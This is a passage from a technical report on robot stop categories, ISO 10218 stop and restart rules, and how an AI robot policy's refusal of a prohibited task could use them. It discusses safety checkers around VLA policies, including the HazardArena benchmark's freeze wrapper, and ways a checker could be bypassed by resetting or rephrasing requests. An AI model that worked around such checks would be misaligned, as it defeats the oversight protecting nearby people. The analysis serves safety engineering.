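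*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes software that combines the chunk and the controller. It converts the chunk's commands into a continuous trajectory, and a filter sets the arm's speed along it. The filter checks 1,000 times a second that the arm could still stop along the trajectory before endangering a person. If a check fails, the filter carries out the last stopping motion that passed.

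The tests used a Franka FR3 arm and two learned policies. One policy produced chunks of 16 commands, and the other, a small VLA policy called SmolVLA, produced chunks of 50. Each command lasted 33 ms. The arm carried out six commands before requesting a new chunk. A full SmolVLA chunk would last 1.65 s.

The trajectory allowed each joint to decelerate at up to 10 rad/s², with the deceleration increasing by at most 400 rad/s³. Under these limits, the example joint would stop in 0.125 s after moving 0.063 rad, half the 0.127 rad of the category 0 stop. One check took 0.2 ms on average, so the filter adds little to the reaction time. The arm can stay on the path while stopping only if enough planned motion remains. At 5 rad/s², the example joint needs 0.1 rad to stop, or three commands' worth of planned motion. If only one command is left when the stop begins, the arm has to leave the path or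 guess how it continues.

Across three tasks near people, with 30 runs per condition, the policies succeeded about 80 per cent of the time both with and without the filter. Every run without the filter broke a safety limit, and none with it did. On a block-sorting task, the policies succeeded in only 43 per cent of runs with a rival filter that steered the arm away from the person, compared with 80 per cent with the first filter, because the rival often pushed the arm into poses that were not in the training data. Römer and colleagues also gave the policies images and joint angles but no joint speeds, so that halting the arm would not produce unusual inputs.

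This is good evidence that a policy can continue after an outside controller has braked it, but it bears less directly on refusal. The trigger was a person's position, which the system could measure, and detecting a prohibited task would require a different detector. The filter also leaves the motors on, so the policies never had to resume after a power cut.

### Category 1 as a refusal

A category 1 stop advances the task slightly before the robot halts. Staying on the path helps when the robot will later continue, but a refusing robot has no reason to stay on it. If the example arm is moving a blade towards something it should not cut, on-path braking brings the blade 8 cm closer. Off-path braking may shorten that distance, but the end point is less predictable. As with category 0, gravity can also advance the task after the arm has stopped.

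A category 1 stop puts less stress on the arm and its load than a category 0 stop, because the joints do not drop before the brakes engage and the brakes do not wear from stopping a moving arm. The final power cut poses the same risks as in category 0 if the gripper needs power to hold its load or the arm has trapped someone.

A category 1 stop requires working drives and a working controller, and it is possible from any pose in which the arm can brake. If the braking ramp fails, a category 0 stop is the backup. In a system with action chunks, engineers also have to let the controller interrupt a chunk.

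Restarting is no easier than after category 0. After either stop, Doosan Robotics requires the operator to release the stop and switch the servos back on. At the earlier estimate of 8,000 refusals a year, operators would have to do this 8,000 times a year.

The log shows that the robot braked under control rather than simply losing power, which helps rule out some faults. It doesn't show whether the policy refused a task. The protective-stop inputs on ABB's IRC5 controller also trigger a category 1 stop by default, so a declined task and a person stepping through a light curtain would leave the same deceleration ramp, followed by zero motor current.

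## Category 2: stopping and holding under power

In a category 2 stop, the arm slows to a stop as it does in category 1, but the motors stay powered afterward. The holding brakes stay open, so the motors alone keep the arm up.

### How a motor holds a joint still

A position controller compares the joint's measured angle with a target angle many times a second and sets the motor torque from the difference. In its simplest form it works like a spring, pushing the joint back harder the further it is from its target. In the running example, gravity accelerates an unsupported joint at 4 rad/s². If the controller produces 400 rad/s² of correction per radian of error, the joint settles 4/400 = 0.01 rad below its target, and the gripper hangs 8 mm too low.

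Controllers can remove this sag by calculating the torque needed to counter gravity in the current pose and adding it in advance, or by raising the torque until no error remains. Either way, the motor ends up supplying the torque that balances the arm and its load.

A motor that holds a joint still does no mechanical work, but its current heats the windings. The heating rate grows with the square of the current. The example joint draws 2.25 times its holding current while braking, so it heats about five times as fast. Braking lasts 0.2 s, but a hold may last for hours. A small servo that overheats may switch off, and an arm without brakes then falls.

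### From monitored stop to monitored standstill

The same position controller usually moves the arm and holds it in place, and it normally has no safety rating. A separate safety function therefore has to check that the arm stays where it stopped.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 called this arrangement a "safety-rated monitored stop" and listed it among four techniques for collaborative operation, in which people and robots share a workspace. As Nelson Shea describes it in *Collaborative Robot Technical Specification ISO/TS 15066 Update*, the robot stops before a worker enters the shared space, and its drives stay on while the worker loads a part into the gripper or inspects the work. The robot starts moving again when the worker leaves. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a supplement to the 2011 edition, kept the name.

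In a monitored stop, the person and the robot never move in the shared space at the same time, so "collaborative" was always a loose description. Universal Robots' *Table 2*, which explains the four collaborative techniques, predicted that the monitored stop would lose that label. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) gives monitored standstill its own clause under "Other safety functions" and lists only the other three techniques in its clause on collaborative applications. The European edition from CEN explains that the standard no longer uses the term "collaborative operation" because only an application can be collaborative.

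Hartmann and colleagues count monitored standstill among the items missing from the 2011 edition, although their comparison also lists the older monitored stop. Monitored standstill now has a separate clause, but the function is largely the same. The new name suits refusal better because a standstill can follow any kind of stop and does not imply that a person is nearby.

Both names will remain in use for a while. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, last modified in May 2026, uses the new name and still presents monitored standstill as a collaborative technique. The company's current robots are certified under the 2011 edition, and it plans to certify them under the new one by January 2027.

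The required reliability now depends on the robot. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition requires Performance Level d for most robots but only level b, the second lowest of five, for Class I robots. These have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a top speed of 250 mm/s. A small laboratory arm in this class could therefore have a less reliable monitor than a factory robot.

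### When the monitor detects motion

If a joint moves during the hold, the usual reaction is to cut its torque. In SEW-Eurodrive's *SS2-t*, the drive switches to safe torque off, and a mechanical brake then has to keep the axis still. Rainbow Robotics, a Korean robot maker, specifies a category 0 stop. On the CRB 15000, the integrator can choose a category 0 or category 1 stop, according to ABB's *Modify the Standstill Supervision settings* (2022), but the supervision is inactive until someone adds it.

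The monitor needs a tolerance, because a powered joint always moves slightly. Suppose it allows the example joint 0.01 rad, and the motor loses its torque during a hold. Gravity moves the joint 0.01 rad in 0.07 s, and the joint is then turning at 0.28 rad/s. The monitor trips, and the brake takes 50 ms to engage and another 48 ms to stop the joint. The joint turns 0.041 rad in total, and the gripper falls 3.3 cm. The monitor limits the fall but cannot prevent it, so a person's hand should not be directly under a suspended load even during a monitored standstill.

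A safety function can monitor the hold without monitoring the braking before it. SEW-Eurodrive's function starts checking the position only after a set time. If that time is one second and the braking fails, the example joint travels as far as it does in a category 1 stop with a one-second timer. Arms from Doosan Robotics use the same fallback for failed braking in category 2 as in category 1.

### Why an emergency stop cannot end in a powered hold

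ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, according to Elektor's *Functional Safety and its Application to Automated Industrial Cobots*. ISO 10218-1 incorporates ISO 13850 by reference, so the limit also applies to industrial robots.

A person who presses the emergency stop may not know what has gone wrong. The fault could be in the drive, the position sensor or the controller, and a powered hold depends on all three. If a fault makes the motor accelerate the example joint downwards at 10 rad/s² during a hold, a working monitor limits the movement to 0.058 rad, or about 5 cm at the gripper. Without a monitor, the motor keeps driving until the arm hits something. Once the power is off and the brakes have closed, the same fault cannot move the arm.

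Doosan Robotics' published failure rates show that this argument concerns the arm's final state more than the reliability of the stop. The company gives the same rate for its category 1 and category 2 stops, 4.63 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 2.2 million hours. A rule based only on failure rate that allowed category 1 would therefore also allow category 2. The rate for cutting the torque and closing the brakes at once is about 16 times lower.

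Brakes can also fail. Universal Robots' *Safe Brake System* describes how the company's UR Series robots check their brakes before switching off their motors, including after an emergency stop. If the brakes have not engaged, the motors stay on and hold the arm until an operator powers it off in a controlled way. Holding the arm under power is safer than letting it fall, although an emergency stop should normally end with the power off.

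When a robot declines a task, its drives are usually working properly and the problem is the task. Refusals can therefore use category 2 despite the emergency-stop rule. The rule is still a reason not to rely on a powered hold alone. The robot also needs an emergency stop that works when the hold fails, and a monitor that can cut the power.

### What the log records

The table continues the running example, with motor current as a multiple of the holding current and friction ignored. In the last row, somebody presses down on the gripper, adding half as much torque as gravity does.

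| Time or event | Motor current | Joint speed | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 0 s | 1 | 1.0 rad/s | 0 rad |
| 0 to 0.2 s | 2.25 | Falls evenly to 0 | Rises to 0.1 rad |
| From 0.2 s | 1 | 0 | 0.1 rad |
| Somebody presses down | 1.5 | Briefly above 0 | About 0.105 rad, then back to 0.1 rad |

A category 2 stop can be recognised by a steady current in a joint that has stopped. If a robot's category 1 stop cuts power after one second, a longer hold under current rules out category 1. The steady current only approximately matches the gravity load. If friction can carry 20 per cent of that load, the current may settle anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 times the calculated value, depending on how the joint came to rest.

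An axis held under power is not perfectly still. Its measured angle may flicker by an encoder step or two, and the motor current fluctuates as the controller corrects it. Machine controllers allow for this; in a Siemens controller, for example, ordinary standstill monitoring raises an alarm only when an axis leaves a set tolerance.

A push changes the current and moves the joint slightly while the commanded position stays constant. In the example, pressing down raises the current and lifting the gripper lowers it. If somebody takes the part out of the gripper, the current settles at a lower level and the joint returns to the same angle. A sudden push as strong as gravity would move the joint by about 0.01 rad and trip the monitor. The current would then fall to zero, and the arm would drop until the brake caught it. An investigator could mistake this for a drive fault unless the log also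 recorded why the monitor cut the power.

### A monitored hold and a policy's hold command

A policy's hold command can produce the same trace as a monitored standstill, because the position controller receives a constant target in both cases. The two differ in what keeps the target constant and what happens if the arm moves anyway.

In a monitored standstill, the safety function stores the position at which the arm stopped and checks every later position measurement against it. The hold continues until a reset or restart condition ends it. By contrast, a hold command from a learned policy lasts only until the policy's next output. Römer and colleagues requested a new action chunk from the policies they tested every 0.2 s. At that rate, a one-minute refusal requires 300 outputs in a row that keep the arm still. If each output had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of producing motion, the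 arm would move within the minute in 26 per cent of refusals.

In practice, successive decisions are not independent, because the camera image hardly changes while the arm stands still. A policy that holds once may therefore keep holding much more reliably than calculated. The hold is most likely to fail when the scene changes, such as when a shadow appears or a hand reaches in, which is also when unexpected motion is most dangerous.

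An arm can creep while every command is zero, because some controllers treat a command as a displacement from the measured pose. If the joint slips slightly between commands, the lower pose becomes the new target. A slip of 0.0002 rad per command, at 30 commands a second, adds up to 0.36 rad in a minute and lowers the example gripper by 29 cm. A monitor that compares the pose with a fixed reference would detect this in less than two seconds.

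Setting every output to zero may release the load. The policy's output usually includes a value for the gripper, and zero can mean open, closed or halfway, depending on the robot's convention. A hold command therefore has to repeat the gripper's last state. Monitored standstill, as ISO 10218-1 defines it, covers the robot but not its gripper, so the integrator also has to decide separately how the gripper behaves.

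Engineers can combine the two by letting the policy, or a separate checker, request a category 2 stop that the robot's safety system carries out and monitors. The controller must also discard the policy's later commands. Otherwise the policy could start to move the arm during the standstill, and the monitor would cut the power.

### Where holding does harm

A hold freezes the arm's position but does not stop everything the arm is doing to its surroundings. Holding can cause harm in four common situations.

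Pressing is the most direct danger to people. If the controller's target lies 0.01 rad beyond the surface of a trapped hand, the example motor pushes on the hand with a torque equal to the gravity load on the joint. A controller that raises its torque until the error disappears will push harder, up to its force or current limit. According to IBF Solutions, the robot standard classifies contact that clamps a body part so it cannot move away as quasi-static, and sets force and pressure limits for it. Not every powered hold keeps pressing. In collision tests by Svarny and colleagues, the UR10e bounced back after its category 2 stop.

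Manufacturers have added movements to relieve pressure on a trapped person. ABB's *Overview of robot stopping functions* describes a collision response in which the robot stops on its brakes, restores power and backs a short distance along its path. Doosan Robotics' "Reflex Stop" yields briefly to the external force before the monitored hold begins. Motoman's *Output Collaborative Robot Stop State to Stack Light*, a note from Yaskawa's American robot business, describes arms that can escape from clamping before they enter a monitored stop. These responses depend on detecting a collision, so a robot that stops because its task is prohibited might make none of these movements, even while its gripper is pressing on someone.

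If a robot holds its position while pouring drain cleaner into a kettle, the liquid keeps flowing. At 50 ml a second, half a litre reaches the kettle in ten seconds. Cutting the power would not help, because the brakes would hold the bottle at the same tilt. The robot has to turn the bottle upright before holding still.

Heating and abrasion can get worse when the arm stops. If a robot freezes while sweeping a heat gun across a surface, the heat concentrates on one spot, and a spinning grinder held in place concentrates wear in the same way. Stopping the arm does not necessarily stop the tool, so the refusal needs a separate command to switch it off.

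A suspended load can endanger a person waiting to receive it. Suppose a worker on a ladder has reached for a heavy part when the robot refuses to hand it over. The worker may pull on the part, which can move the arm beyond the monitor's tolerance and cut the power. Lowering the part to a shelf would be safer, but somebody has to define that movement in advance and check that the space below is clear.

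### Category 2 as a refusal

When the arm is moving through free space, a category 2 stop is a strong candidate for refusal. The arm continues the task only for the braking distance, which is 8 cm at the gripper in the running example. The arm does not drop, a gripper that needs power keeps its grip, and the brakes do not wear.

An arm can make a category 2 stop in any pose where its drives can brake and support it, including halfway through a task. After a power loss or drive failure, it can't make this stop and has to rely on its mechanical brakes. Because the arm stays powered, it can still endanger people nearby, so the monitor matters more here than in category 1.

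Resuming work is easier after a category 2 stop than after the other two categories. Rainbow Robotics notes that the robot is ready for use as soon as the danger is gone, because its power stayed on. This is also a risk, because the standards let some monitored stops reset automatically, which would undo a refusal.

A refusal that uses a category 2 stop is also easy to overlook. Motoman warns that an operator may not notice when an arm enters a monitored stop, and suggests showing the state on a stack light, a column of coloured lamps. A lamp or status signal that shows only "monitored standstill" would not distinguish a refusal from a pause triggered by a light curtain, so the controller has to record the reason when it orders the stop.

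## The protective stop and its restart rules

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for robot systems in an industrial environment* (2020), a draft of the current standard, defines a protective stop as one that ends motion "for protective and safeguarding purposes" and keeps the program logic so that the robot can restart. The draft definition does not specify whether the motors keep their power, how hard the arm brakes or whether the tool stays on its path. When someone interrupts a light curtain, a robot can therefore make a protective stop either by braking and holding itself under power or by cutting its power at once.

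The 2011 edition required every robot to have at least one protective stop function for connecting external protective devices, according to a clause cited by the OPC Foundation, which publishes a data-exchange standard for industrial equipment. Manufacturers had to provide the input and the stop, but had some choice about how the robot moved as it stopped.

### The same function on four robots

On the IRC5 controller, ABB lets the integrator choose category 0 or category 1 for the protective stop. Three safety inputs can trigger it. "Automatic Stop" works only in automatic mode, while "General Stop" and "Superior Stop" also work in manual mode, when a person moves the arm with a handheld control. On the IRB 14000, a small two-armed robot, ABB configures the protective stop as category 0.

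Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* offers the widest choice: safe torque off, safe stop 1 or safe stop 2. Universal Robots uses a category 2 stop, which it calls a "safeguard stop".

| Robot or controller | Maker's name for the stop | Stop category |
|---|---|---|
| ABB IRC5 | Protective stop | 0 or 1 (default 1) |
| ABB IRB 14000 | Safety stop or protective stop | 0 |
| Doosan Robotics arms | Protective stop | 0, 1 or 2 |
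| Universal Robots arms | Safeguard stop | 2 |

Specifying that a robot should refuse "with a protective stop" therefore does not determine how it stops. The emergency stop also varies, although it cannot end in a powered hold. It is category 0 by default on the IRC5, safe stop 1 by default on Doosan's arms, and category 1 on Universal Robots' arms.

### Two meanings at Universal Robots

Universal Robots uses "protective stop" in two senses on one page. Its table of stop categories lists the term with "safeguard stop" under category 2. In its description of power and force limiting, which keeps contact forces low enough for people to work near the arm, the term refers to a stop triggered when a force or torque exceeds its limit. The same page assigns stops for exceeded safety limits to category 1 or 0. The company's glossary uses the term for a category 0 stop, as noted in the introduction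 to stop functions.

Distinguishing the stops by their trigger resolves the conflict. An external device, such as a laser scanner, triggers a safeguard stop, which therefore matches the protective stop in the 2011 clause. The robot's own monitoring triggers the stop after an exceeded limit. Both protect people, and the broad definition in the 2020 draft would cover both, but a technician responds to them differently. After a safeguard stop, the technician checks who entered the area. After an exceeded limit, the technician looks for a collision, a wrong payload setting or a fault. If a developer recorded refusals as "protective stops" on one of these arms, the technician would probably start by looking for the wrong cause.

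### Stopping functions in the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition has three stopping functions, and the committee added the normal stop last. The 2020 draft had clauses for only the emergency and protective stops. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the normal stop should let an operator stop the machine safely at the end of a shift, for example without the gripper unintentionally releasing its load. It should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop, which people press when they have no better way to stop a machine. Matthias Umbreit, who wrote the article, is active in the ISO robotics committee, so his account of its intentions carries some weight.

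Under the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive, a machine must cut the energy supply to the actuators concerned after a normal stop. An operational stop, the directive's counterpart of the protective stop, may leave the supply on, but the machine must then monitor and maintain the standstill. The safeguard stop on Universal Robots' arms fits this rule, since it ends in a monitored standstill.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, a binding annex in the 2025 edition lists the safety functions in a table, with each one's triggering event and intended result. Universal Robots counts 15 explicitly defined safety functions, up from four in the 2011 edition. An engineer could describe refusal the same way. The intended result, that the robot is stationary and has discarded the instruction, is fairly easy to write down. The triggering event is much harder, because no switch or sensor detects that somebody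 has asked for something the robot should not do.

### Restart interlock and reset

A restart interlock keeps a stopped robot from moving again merely because the cause of the stop has gone away. The usual sequence, with a light curtain as the trigger, has four steps:

1. A person walks through the curtain, and the robot stops.
2. The person leaves, and the curtain is clear again. The interlock keeps the robot stopped.
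3. An operator checks that nobody is inside the cell and presses reset. This ends the stop without moving the robot.
4. The operator gives a separate start command, and the program continues.

Separating reset from start gives the operator a chance to notice a mistake before anything moves. It also protects people inside the cell, because a light curtain detects someone crossing the opening but not someone standing behind it. A robot that restarted as soon as the curtain cleared could hit a person who had walked all the way in. A scanner that covers the whole floor of the cell does not have this gap, so an automatic restart may be acceptable. The Machinery Directive allows machinery in automatic mode to restart on its own if this does not create a hazard.

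The 2025 edition has a clause on the start and restart interlock and reset, and an annex diagram showing how to implement them. Hartmann and colleagues list this function among those completely missing from the 2011 edition. Universal Robots says the change is from "not explicitly required" to a mandatory, safety-rated interlock.

Manufacturers' restart procedures differ as much as their stops. A safeguard stop on a Universal Robots arm can end automatically or require a manual reset. The only recovery procedure ABB specifies for the IRB 14000 is restoring motor power. A person can make a Doosan Robotics arm resume work by pushing it, if the "Nudge" function is enabled and the tool is inside a configured collaborative zone.

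Restarting the arm with a nudge is convenient for a worker who has just stepped away from it, but a nudge would be a poor way to end a refusal. Someone could bump the arm by accident and restart the prohibited task, and anyone who wanted the task done could just push the arm.

Keeping the program logic, as the draft describes, suits a protective stop because everyone still wants the task done and the robot should continue where it left off. It doesn't suit a refusal, which rejects the task itself. If an arm refuses to pour drain cleaner, but a reset and start command return it to the same instruction, the stop has only delayed the pouring. After a refusal, the controller should discard the instruction and the rest of the action chunk, and the next start should require a new instruction.

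### How reliable the stop has to be

ISO 13849-1 rates safety functions by Performance Level, from a to e, and IEC 62061 rates them by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), with higher numbers for greater reliability. Both standards limit the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that could leave the function unable to protect anyone. They also set requirements for design and testing.

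According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition set one general requirement, Performance Level d or SIL 2, for all robots. The 2025 edition keeps it for Class II but lowers it to Performance Level b or SIL 1 for the small Class I arms. Performance Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Level b allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous operation. The lower requirement makes sense for an arm that can barely hurt anyone by moving, but less sense if the arm is holding a scalpel or an open bottle of acid, because the class limits ignore the danger of the load.

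Part 2 has default ratings that the integrator can replace after a more thorough risk assessment. IBF Solutions lists Performance Level d for the protective stop but only c for the emergency stop. The higher rating fits the protective stop's role, which is to routinely keep people from being hit. Doosan Robotics describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure that should not serve as a safeguard. In its own products, though, Doosan rates the emergency stop e and the protective stop d.

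Doosan gives a rate of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the protective stop, or one in 5.6 million hours. It gives a higher rate, 4.63 × 10⁻⁷, for controlled braking, so the protective stop figure presumably covers only detecting the signal and ordering the stop. The two rates add up to 6.41 × 10⁻⁷, which is still within the range for Performance Level d. An integrator has to rate the whole chain because the light curtain, the controller and the part that stops the motor can each fail.

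Many protective-stop circuits, including the three inputs on ABB's IRC5, use a "Category 3" architecture. In this architecture, a single fault cannot disable the safety function, typically because two channels check each other. Universal Robots warns readers not to confuse the term with a stop category, and there is no stop category numbered 3.

### Legal status and scope

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), published on 7 September 2026, added both parts of the 2025 edition to the list of harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. If a manufacturer follows a listed standard, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The standard remains voluntary, so a manufacturer can demonstrate conformity in another way.

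This status ends on 20 January 2027, 135 days after the decision added the robot standard to the list. On that date, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the directive and the decision repeals the whole list. The decision applies only to the directive, so it does not create a presumption of conformity with the new regulation. The 2011 edition also stays on the list until January 2027, because the decision inserts the new edition without deleting the old one.

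CEN approved the 2025 edition without modification, required its member bodies to adopt it by September 2025, and set March 2027 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards. This contradicts Hartmann and colleagues' description of the edition as an international document without mandatory regional endorsement.

The legal status matters for refusal only where the standard applies. The standard does not cover household and public service robots, so it does not require the maker of a kitchen robot to provide a protective stop.

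Even in a factory or laboratory, the ISO standard excludes hazards from mounting an arm on a mobile platform and hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids and bases. Drain cleaner is usually a strong base, so when a laboratory arm holds a bottle of it, the standard covers the arm's movement but not the danger of the contents.

One part of the standard's scope favours including refusal, because it covers hazards that arise under specified conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as in intended use. A company selling an arm that accepts typed instructions can foresee that somebody will type a harmful one, so it would have a reason to consider such instructions in its risk assessment. This is an inference from the scope, and a robot manufacturer could reply that it supplies only the arm, while the integrator chooses the learned policy and is responsible for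 the complete application under Part 2.

### Is a refusal a normal stop?

A safety engineer could reason that a protective stop is a safety function, so every component performing it needs a reliability rating. A learned policy's output has no such rating, so the policy cannot itself perform a protective stop. By this reasoning, when the policy refuses by commanding zero motion, the robot makes a normal stop.

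The 2020 draft distinguishes the control program, which defines the robot's built-in capabilities, from the task program, which an integrator or user writes for a particular job. A learned policy takes the place of the task program. Neither a policy nor a hand-written task program makes a protective stop by pausing the arm for ten seconds, however reliably it does so.

Testing alone could hardly close the gap. Suppose a robot receives two prohibited requests an hour, and its developer wants fewer than one missed refusal in a million hours, the upper limit for Performance Level d. The policy may then miss at most one request in two million. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about six million prohibited requests without a miss, or 750 years at the earlier estimate of 8,000 refusals a year. The comparison is rough, because a missed refusal is not always dangerous and engineers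 do not rate safety functions by waiting for failures. They rely on known components, duplicated channels and diagnostics, but these cannot be used to predict how a network will respond to an instruction it has never received.

However, it does not follow that a refusal is a normal stop. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 series calls for a safety function for the normal stop too, so an unrated policy cannot perform that by itself either. The Machinery Directive's normal stop also ends with the power off, whereas a hold command leaves it on. A robot that is only obeying a hold command is still running its task program, at zero speed, and has performed none of the standard's stopping functions.

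Whether a refusal resembles a protective stop also depends on the reason for it. If someone tells an arm to swing a hammer while a colleague is within reach, refusing protects the colleague, which is the purpose of a protective stop. If someone tells it to forge a signature in an empty room, nobody nearby needs protection. Using the term for every refusal would stretch it, but calling them all normal stops would hide the cases in which a person was in danger.

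### Requesting a rated stop

Despite the limits on its own output, a policy can trigger a protective stop by switching the signal to a protective-stop input. A separate program that checks instructions and camera images can do the same. The robot's safety system then performs the stop as reliably as it would after a signal from a light curtain. The stop can be category 0, 1 or 2, depending on the robot and its settings.

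This arrangement makes the stop reliable once it is requested, but it does not make the checker any better at deciding when to request it. If the checker fails to recognise drain cleaner, the stop function never receives a signal, whatever its safety rating. An integrator therefore cannot treat the checker as a replacement for a light curtain or a fence.

An unrated checker can still be useful if it can only add stops. The integrator has to wire it so that the checker and the light curtain can each stop the robot alone, and so that the checker cannot cancel the curtain's signal or reset the interlock. The safety inputs on Universal Robots' controllers have two channels, so a checker with a single ordinary output would also need a relay or similar device to switch both.

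The wiring can also determine what happens when the checker crashes. If the checker sends a signal only when it finds a problem, a crash looks the same as approval and the robot keeps moving. If it has to send a continuous permission signal, the robot stops when the signal does. Robot makers already use this approach in the three-position enabling switch on handheld controls. Universal Robots explains that the robot can move only while a person holds the switch in its middle position, and stops if the person lets go or squeezes hard. A software permission signal would also default to stopping, but the robot would then stop whenever the checker's computer stalled.

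### The cost of false requests

A checker will sometimes request unnecessary stops, and how often depends on the number of checks as well as their accuracy. A check every 0.2 s means 18,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the robot stops unnecessarily 1.8 times an hour, or 7,200 times in a year of 250 days with two eight-hour shifts. If an operator needs two minutes to inspect and restart the robot each time, the stops take up 240 hours, or 6 per cent of the working time.

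Checking each instruction once produces far fewer alarms, but most of them may still be false. Suppose one instruction in 1,000 is prohibited, and the checker always catches it but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 instructions it stops the robot about eleven times, and only one stop is justified. Operators who find nothing wrong ten times out of eleven will learn to press reset without looking.

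The harm from a false stop depends on the robot. On the IRB 14000, every protective stop cuts the motor power, and ABB advises against using it for normal program stops because it causes unnecessary wear. A category 2 safeguard stop on a Universal Robots arm mainly causes delay. A checker that is tolerable on the Universal Robots arm could therefore damage the IRB 14000.

Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false stops, but it would also delay genuine ones. With checks 0.2 s apart, the gripper in the running example travels another 16 cm at 0.8 m/s before the stop begins. The rule may also prevent fewer false stops than expected, because successive camera images are nearly identical and a checker that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next.

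An integrator could reserve the rated stop for cases where a delay is dangerous, such as when a blade is moving towards a person. If a doubtful instruction arrives while the arm is at rest, the controller could withhold the start and ask for clarification. Most false alarms would then not trigger the brakes, but the checker would have to judge how urgent a stop is as well as whether the instruction is permissible.

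### What a refusal can borrow

A refusal should have its own trigger, as a protective stop does. If the checker shares a terminal with the light curtain, the controller receives the same signal from both and cannot record which one stopped the robot. A separate input solves this if the controller has one free. On the IRC5, the choice of input also determines whether a refusal works in manual mode, because the "Automatic Stop" input does not work in that mode.

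A latched state persists after its trigger has gone, so the robot does not resume on its own. A checker that detects drain cleaner in one image may no longer detect it once the arm turns the bottle and hides the label. Without a latch, the robot would then continue. The latch has to be outside the policy and the checker, because otherwise the component whose output changed could also release the robot. Latching makes false alarms more disruptive, since the robot stays stopped after each one until a person intervenes.

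The deliberate reset is harder to apply to refusals. Restart rules are written for an operator who wants the cell to be safe but might make a mistake. After a refusal, the person at the reset button may be the one who gave the prohibited instruction. A reset that restored the instruction would turn the refusal into a confirmation prompt. If the reset clears the instruction and the checker examines the next one from scratch, pressing the button does not override the refusal. However, no restart interlock can prevent the person from rephrasing the request until the checker accepts it.

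Universal Robots describes a rule in the 2025 edition, "single point of control", under which only one source at a time can command the robot. External software needs explicit permission to command it, and a person with the handheld control can always take control back. Learned policies often run on a separate computer and send their commands through an external interface. After a refusal, the controller could withdraw the interface's permission, so that the policy could not start another motion until a person restored it. The arm would still need a monitored hold or brakes to stay in place.

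A refusal needs a separate status signal, which existing safety outputs do not provide. The safety outputs that Universal Robots lists indicate an emergency stop, a moving robot, a robot that is not stopping, reduced mode and a safe home position. An integrator would have to add an ordinary output or log entry for "task declined". This signal would not need the stop's safety rating, because nobody's immediate protection depends on it.

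## HazardArena: a separate checker that orders a hold

HazardArena, a simulation benchmark released in April 2026, tests whether VLA policies detect when a familiar action becomes dangerous. Its developers also tested a wrapper, a software checker around the policy that can replace the policy's commands with a hold.

### Safe and unsafe twins

Each dangerous scene in HazardArena has a safe twin with matched objects and layout. The two scenes require similar movements, but the action does harm in only one. In one unsafe scene the robot pushes a metal utensil into a power strip, while in its twin it brings a harmless object to the same place. A policy with the skill for one scene should have the skill for the other, so comparing its behaviour in the two separates skill from judgement.

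The benchmark has 51 tasks: 11 electrical, 11 chemical, nine involving fire, and five each for personal injury, privacy, property and food. The main measurements cover six of them:

- inserting a metal object into an outlet
- dropping a pill or battery into a drinking glass
- putting something harmful in a dog's bowl
- pouring liquid over electronics
- throwing valuables in the bin
- microwaving an egg

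The developers trained four VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter, NORA and π0, on 600 demonstrations of the safe versions only. They then ran each policy 300 times per task, with half of the runs in unsafe scenes.

Training made the policies better at both the safe and unsafe versions of the tasks. Averaged over the six tasks, π0's success rate rose from 3 per cent early in training to 31 per cent at the end in the safe scenes, and from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in the unsafe scenes.

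A success rate cannot distinguish refusals from failed attempts, so HazardArena also records two earlier stages. An attempt begins when the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object or place. Commitment occurs when the robot reaches the position just before the irreversible step, such as holding a vessel above a laptop. The table gives π0's average over the six tasks.

| Stage reached | Safe scenes | Unsafe scenes |
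|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 83% | 77% |
| Commitment | 57% | 52% |
| Completion | 31% | 26% |

In the unsafe scenes, π0 committed to the harmful step in about half of its runs and completed it in about a quarter. Many of the runs that stopped short did so because of partial grasps and slips, not refusal. The egg task had the widest gap between safe and unsafe runs, with π0 committing in 35 per cent of safe runs and 11 per cent of unsafe ones. This may be because an egg is harder to carry, rather than because of caution.

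None of the policies was very capable, with a best result of 47 per cent on any safe task, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a more skilled robot would cause harm. They are better evidence that training on safe tasks alone does not teach a policy to decline unsafe ones. The developers also found this failure in experiments with physical robots.

### How the wrapper stops the arm

The developers call their wrapper the Safety Option Layer. It works without retraining the policy:

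1. The policy receives the camera images and the instruction and outputs its next action as usual.
2. At the start of the run, and about every 20 control steps afterwards, the wrapper asks a judge whether the robot may continue.
3. The wrapper stores the answer and applies it to every action until the next query.
4. If the answer is "allow", the action goes to the robot unchanged. If it is "freeze", the wrapper sends a command for zero motion instead and can also open the gripper.

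The judge comes in two versions. The rule-based version looks up attributes that the developers assigned to each object, such as "liquid source" or "live electrical", and compares them with a short list of forbidden combinations. The other version, a general vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the instruction, a camera image and a label for the planned interaction, such as "pour". It returns a risk score from 0 to 1, a decision and a brief reason.

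Storing the answer saves computation but delays the reaction. If the controller runs 20 steps a second, a hazard that appears just after a query can go unchecked for a second. In that time the gripper in the running example travels 80 cm at 0.8 m/s. The wrapper also has no latch. A later "allow" replaces a freeze, so a change in the camera image could set the arm moving again.

To hold the arm still, the wrapper has to send a target position at or near the current one, because the policies in HazardArena output target positions for the gripper, measured from the robot's base. An output of zeros would send the gripper towards the base.

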